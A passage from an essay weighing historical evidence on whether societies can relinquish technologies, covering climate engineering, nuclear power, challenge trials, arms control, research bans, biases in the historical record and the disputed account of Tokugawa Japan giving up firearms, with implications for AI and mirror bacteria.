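Maas thinks a single country or institution has found it easier to hold back when development was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution owned the work, or when the public disliked it. Mirror bacteria meet the first condition, American germ weapons met the second, and human cloning meets the third. Maas judged in 2022 that AI met these conditions weakly or not at all, and the money companies have since earned from AI supports him on the first.

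### Valuable technologies that stalled

The research group AI Impacts looked for harder tests, cases in which someone had a strong incentive to go ahead. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied climate engineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease naturally. The estimates in the table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

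| | Estimated value forgone | Who did the stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Climate engineering** | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| **Nuclear power** | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Governments and regulators, after local protests grew into national movements |
| **Challenge trials for covid vaccines** | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Ethics boards that review medical research |

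These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and AI Impacts' own figures differ. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the annual cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some countries.

Climate engineering would cost an estimated $1 billion to $10 billion a year, so its benefits would be 100 to 10,000 times its cost. That assumes it works safely, which its opponents doubt. They have also opposed the small experiments that could help settle the question. The restraint depended heavily on scientific opinion and weakened quickly when that opinion shifted. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, and within two years the number of papers rose more than twentyfold.

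Italy banned nuclear power outright, while American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Because fewer plants were built, builders got less practice and plants stayed expensive. Ethics boards were cautious about challenge trials for a different reason. People would blame a board if a volunteer died, but hardly anyone would blame it for deaths an earlier vaccine could have prevented.

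These examples show that opposition can hold back a technology that is very valuable to society. They are weaker evidence that companies will give up a large profit, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI company can charge its customers directly, but much of the value of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public. Any one company in those cases might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

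The cases also count partly against relinquishment. If the estimates are even roughly right, caution about vaccine trials led to at least 100,000 deaths, so a technology can stall without making anyone safer. The degree of control achieved over nuclear power would also not be enough for every danger. Stopping half of all nuclear power stations would remove about half their waste, but stopping half the attempts to make a mirror bacterium might achieve very little, since a single success could be a catastrophe.

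### Why arms control held or failed

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth review weapons agreements from ancient India to the present and attribute their success or failure to desirability and feasibility. An agreement is desirable if governments think a weapon's horrors outweigh its military value. It is feasible if the rules are clear, armies can follow them in practice, each side can see what the others are doing, and few countries have to join.

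Whether governments give up a weapon depends mostly on its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but governments have been much readier to give up chemical weapons because those are less useful. The crossbow extends the evidence for this explanation back to the Middle Ages. The church banned its use against Christians in 1097 and again in 1139, but it was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

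Simple rules have usually lasted longer than complicated ones. Bans on gas and blinding lasers mostly held, but attempts to permit submarines and bombers while restricting their targets collapsed in wartime. Detailed rules worked better between the United States and the Soviet Union, partly because only two governments had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference.

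Fear of retaliation made more difference. Every major power had chemical weapons in the Second World War, but they hardly used them on the battlefield against enemies that could retaliate with their own. Japan used gas against China, which had none. This kind of deterrence suits weapons whose use an enemy can identify and retaliate against, but it would do little against a laboratory accident or an anonymous attack with a virus.

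A technical definition can also leave a loophole. In 1899 European governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres and argued that canisters were not projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that bans on new weapons refer to what a weapon is intended to do, because nobody can predict its technical details. The Biological Weapons Convention takes this approach, and its history shows the drawback that inspectors can't see intentions.

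Scharre and Lamberth call the bans on chemical and biological weapons "two of the most successful weapons bans ever", even though they acknowledge the huge Soviet programme. They count an agreement as a success if it restrains development, numbers, deployment or use. By that standard, a country that keeps gas in storage throughout a war has shown restraint. Joy wanted people not to acquire the dangerous capability at all, and the same record is much worse by his standard. Surveys of arms control therefore tend to make relinquishment look more achievable than it has been.

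### Laws against research

A law against research will probably work less well than a ban on a weapon, because legislators have to define something that scientists are still discovering. After Dolly's birth, members of at least 26 American state legislatures introduced bills against human cloning, with at least 14 definitions between them. Bills in five states seemed to outlaw identical twins but did not cover the method that had produced Dolly. In 2004 voters in Mendocino County, California, banned some genetically modified organisms under a measure that incorrectly defined DNA as a protein.

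Mistakes like these can last a long time. In 1958, when scientists thought few substances caused cancer in animals, the United States banned any food additive found to do so. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress did not change the rule until 1996. A ban can also prevent benefits that nobody foresees. Few people in the 1960s would have guessed that research on bacterial enzymes would lead to gene splicing, and then to insulin made by bacteria.

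These examples are better evidence for drafting bans narrowly and reviewing them regularly than for the claim that bans fail. Badly worded cloning laws did not lead to a cloned child. Codes of conduct and limits on publication are more flexible than bans, but they depend on cooperation, and He Jiankui ignored the code that existed.

Researchers can also move to a country with looser rules, as some stem cell scientists did. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that whole fields rarely follow them, because innovation usually depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and suppliers in a few cities, which are hard to rebuild elsewhere. American regulation seems to have slowed nuclear power worldwide, since countries still building plants use types of reactor developed before 1970. He concludes that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing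 others from copying it.

Heninger's argument is encouraging for efforts to prevent mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. It is less encouraging for AI, which already exists and which anyone with a copy of a model can send abroad, although he thinks governments could still control the chips. He also cautions that most of the global pauses he knows of have lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a ban meant to last for centuries.

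### What the record leaves out

These lists all depend on what people happened to record. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies on how technologies fall out of use, describes an "innovation bias" in research on technology, which has paid more attention to the rise of technologies than to their decline. People also forget weapons that nobody built, so Maas thinks his list underestimates how often restraint has occurred.

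Secrecy hides failures as well. Seventeen years passed between the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and Pasechnik's defection. A 1985 survey of successful treaties could reasonably have included the convention, and a survey today may include some other promise that a government is secretly breaking. This problem is worst for technologies that are hardest to inspect, so their compliance records deserve the least trust.

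An invented example shows how far the two biases can distort a count. Suppose governments made 100 promises to abstain and kept exactly half. Historians remember 30 of the broken promises but only ten of the kept ones, because nothing dramatic followed when a promise was kept. If historians know about all the cheating, restraint seems to have worked in 25% of the remembered cases. If 20 of the 30 cheats were never caught, it seems to have worked in 75%. Nobody can recover the true rate from the list without knowing how much has been forgotten or concealed, and adding more cases collected in the same way would not help.

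A project dropped for its cost or poor performance can later look as if it was abandoned out of caution. Maas warns of the opposite mistake, assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked. One way to tell the difference is to find out what the decision-makers believed at the time. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought a determined effort would probably succeed, so their advice was more than a technical judgement. South Africa dismantled bombs that it had already built. The absence of Drexler's assemblers is not evidence of restraint, since nobody knew how to make them.

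### Whether Japan gave up the gun

The best-known story of relinquishment is about Japan, and historians of Japan dispute it. In his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, the Dartmouth professor Noel Perrin described how Japan adopted firearms in the sixteenth century, then went back to the sword for more than 200 years. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), Perrin thought this proved that people can control technology. The reviewer doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal society during a long peace could prove so much.

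Scharre and Lamberth, drawing on Perrin, call Tokugawa Japan's control of guns one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control of the country in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city, required its approval for every order and paid them whether they made guns or not. It later bought 250 to 300 small guns every second year. At that rate, a century of production would have armed at most 3% of Japan's 500,000 samurai. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old.

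*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains why Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. An order of 1588 told peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mainly used it to restrict who could carry swords, which marked a man's class. Villagers kept firearms to hunt and protect their crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain in 1745, 955 households had 436 guns, nearly one for every two households, and by 1836 they had 586.

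These figures are consistent with part of Perrin's story. Japan's military firearms did fall far behind, and its people seldom used guns against one another. But the long peace explains much of this, even if nobody decided to give up guns. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that the government never officially outlawed guns and that there were almost no battles in which they would have been useful. They contrast Japan with England, where Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but 20 years later, when he was at war with France, allowed every male aged 16 or over to have them.

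Perrin's version has lasted partly because both sides of the gun-control debate can use it. Enomoto found supporters of gun control citing it as a success and an American gun-rights advocate citing it as a product of dictatorship. Some Japanese scholars of international relations also repeated it, because they relied more on English-language literature than on Japanese historians. Maas's essay also lists a 250-year "firearms ban". Several surveys that include the same famous case may all be repeating one book, so their agreement adds little evidence until somebody checks the archives.
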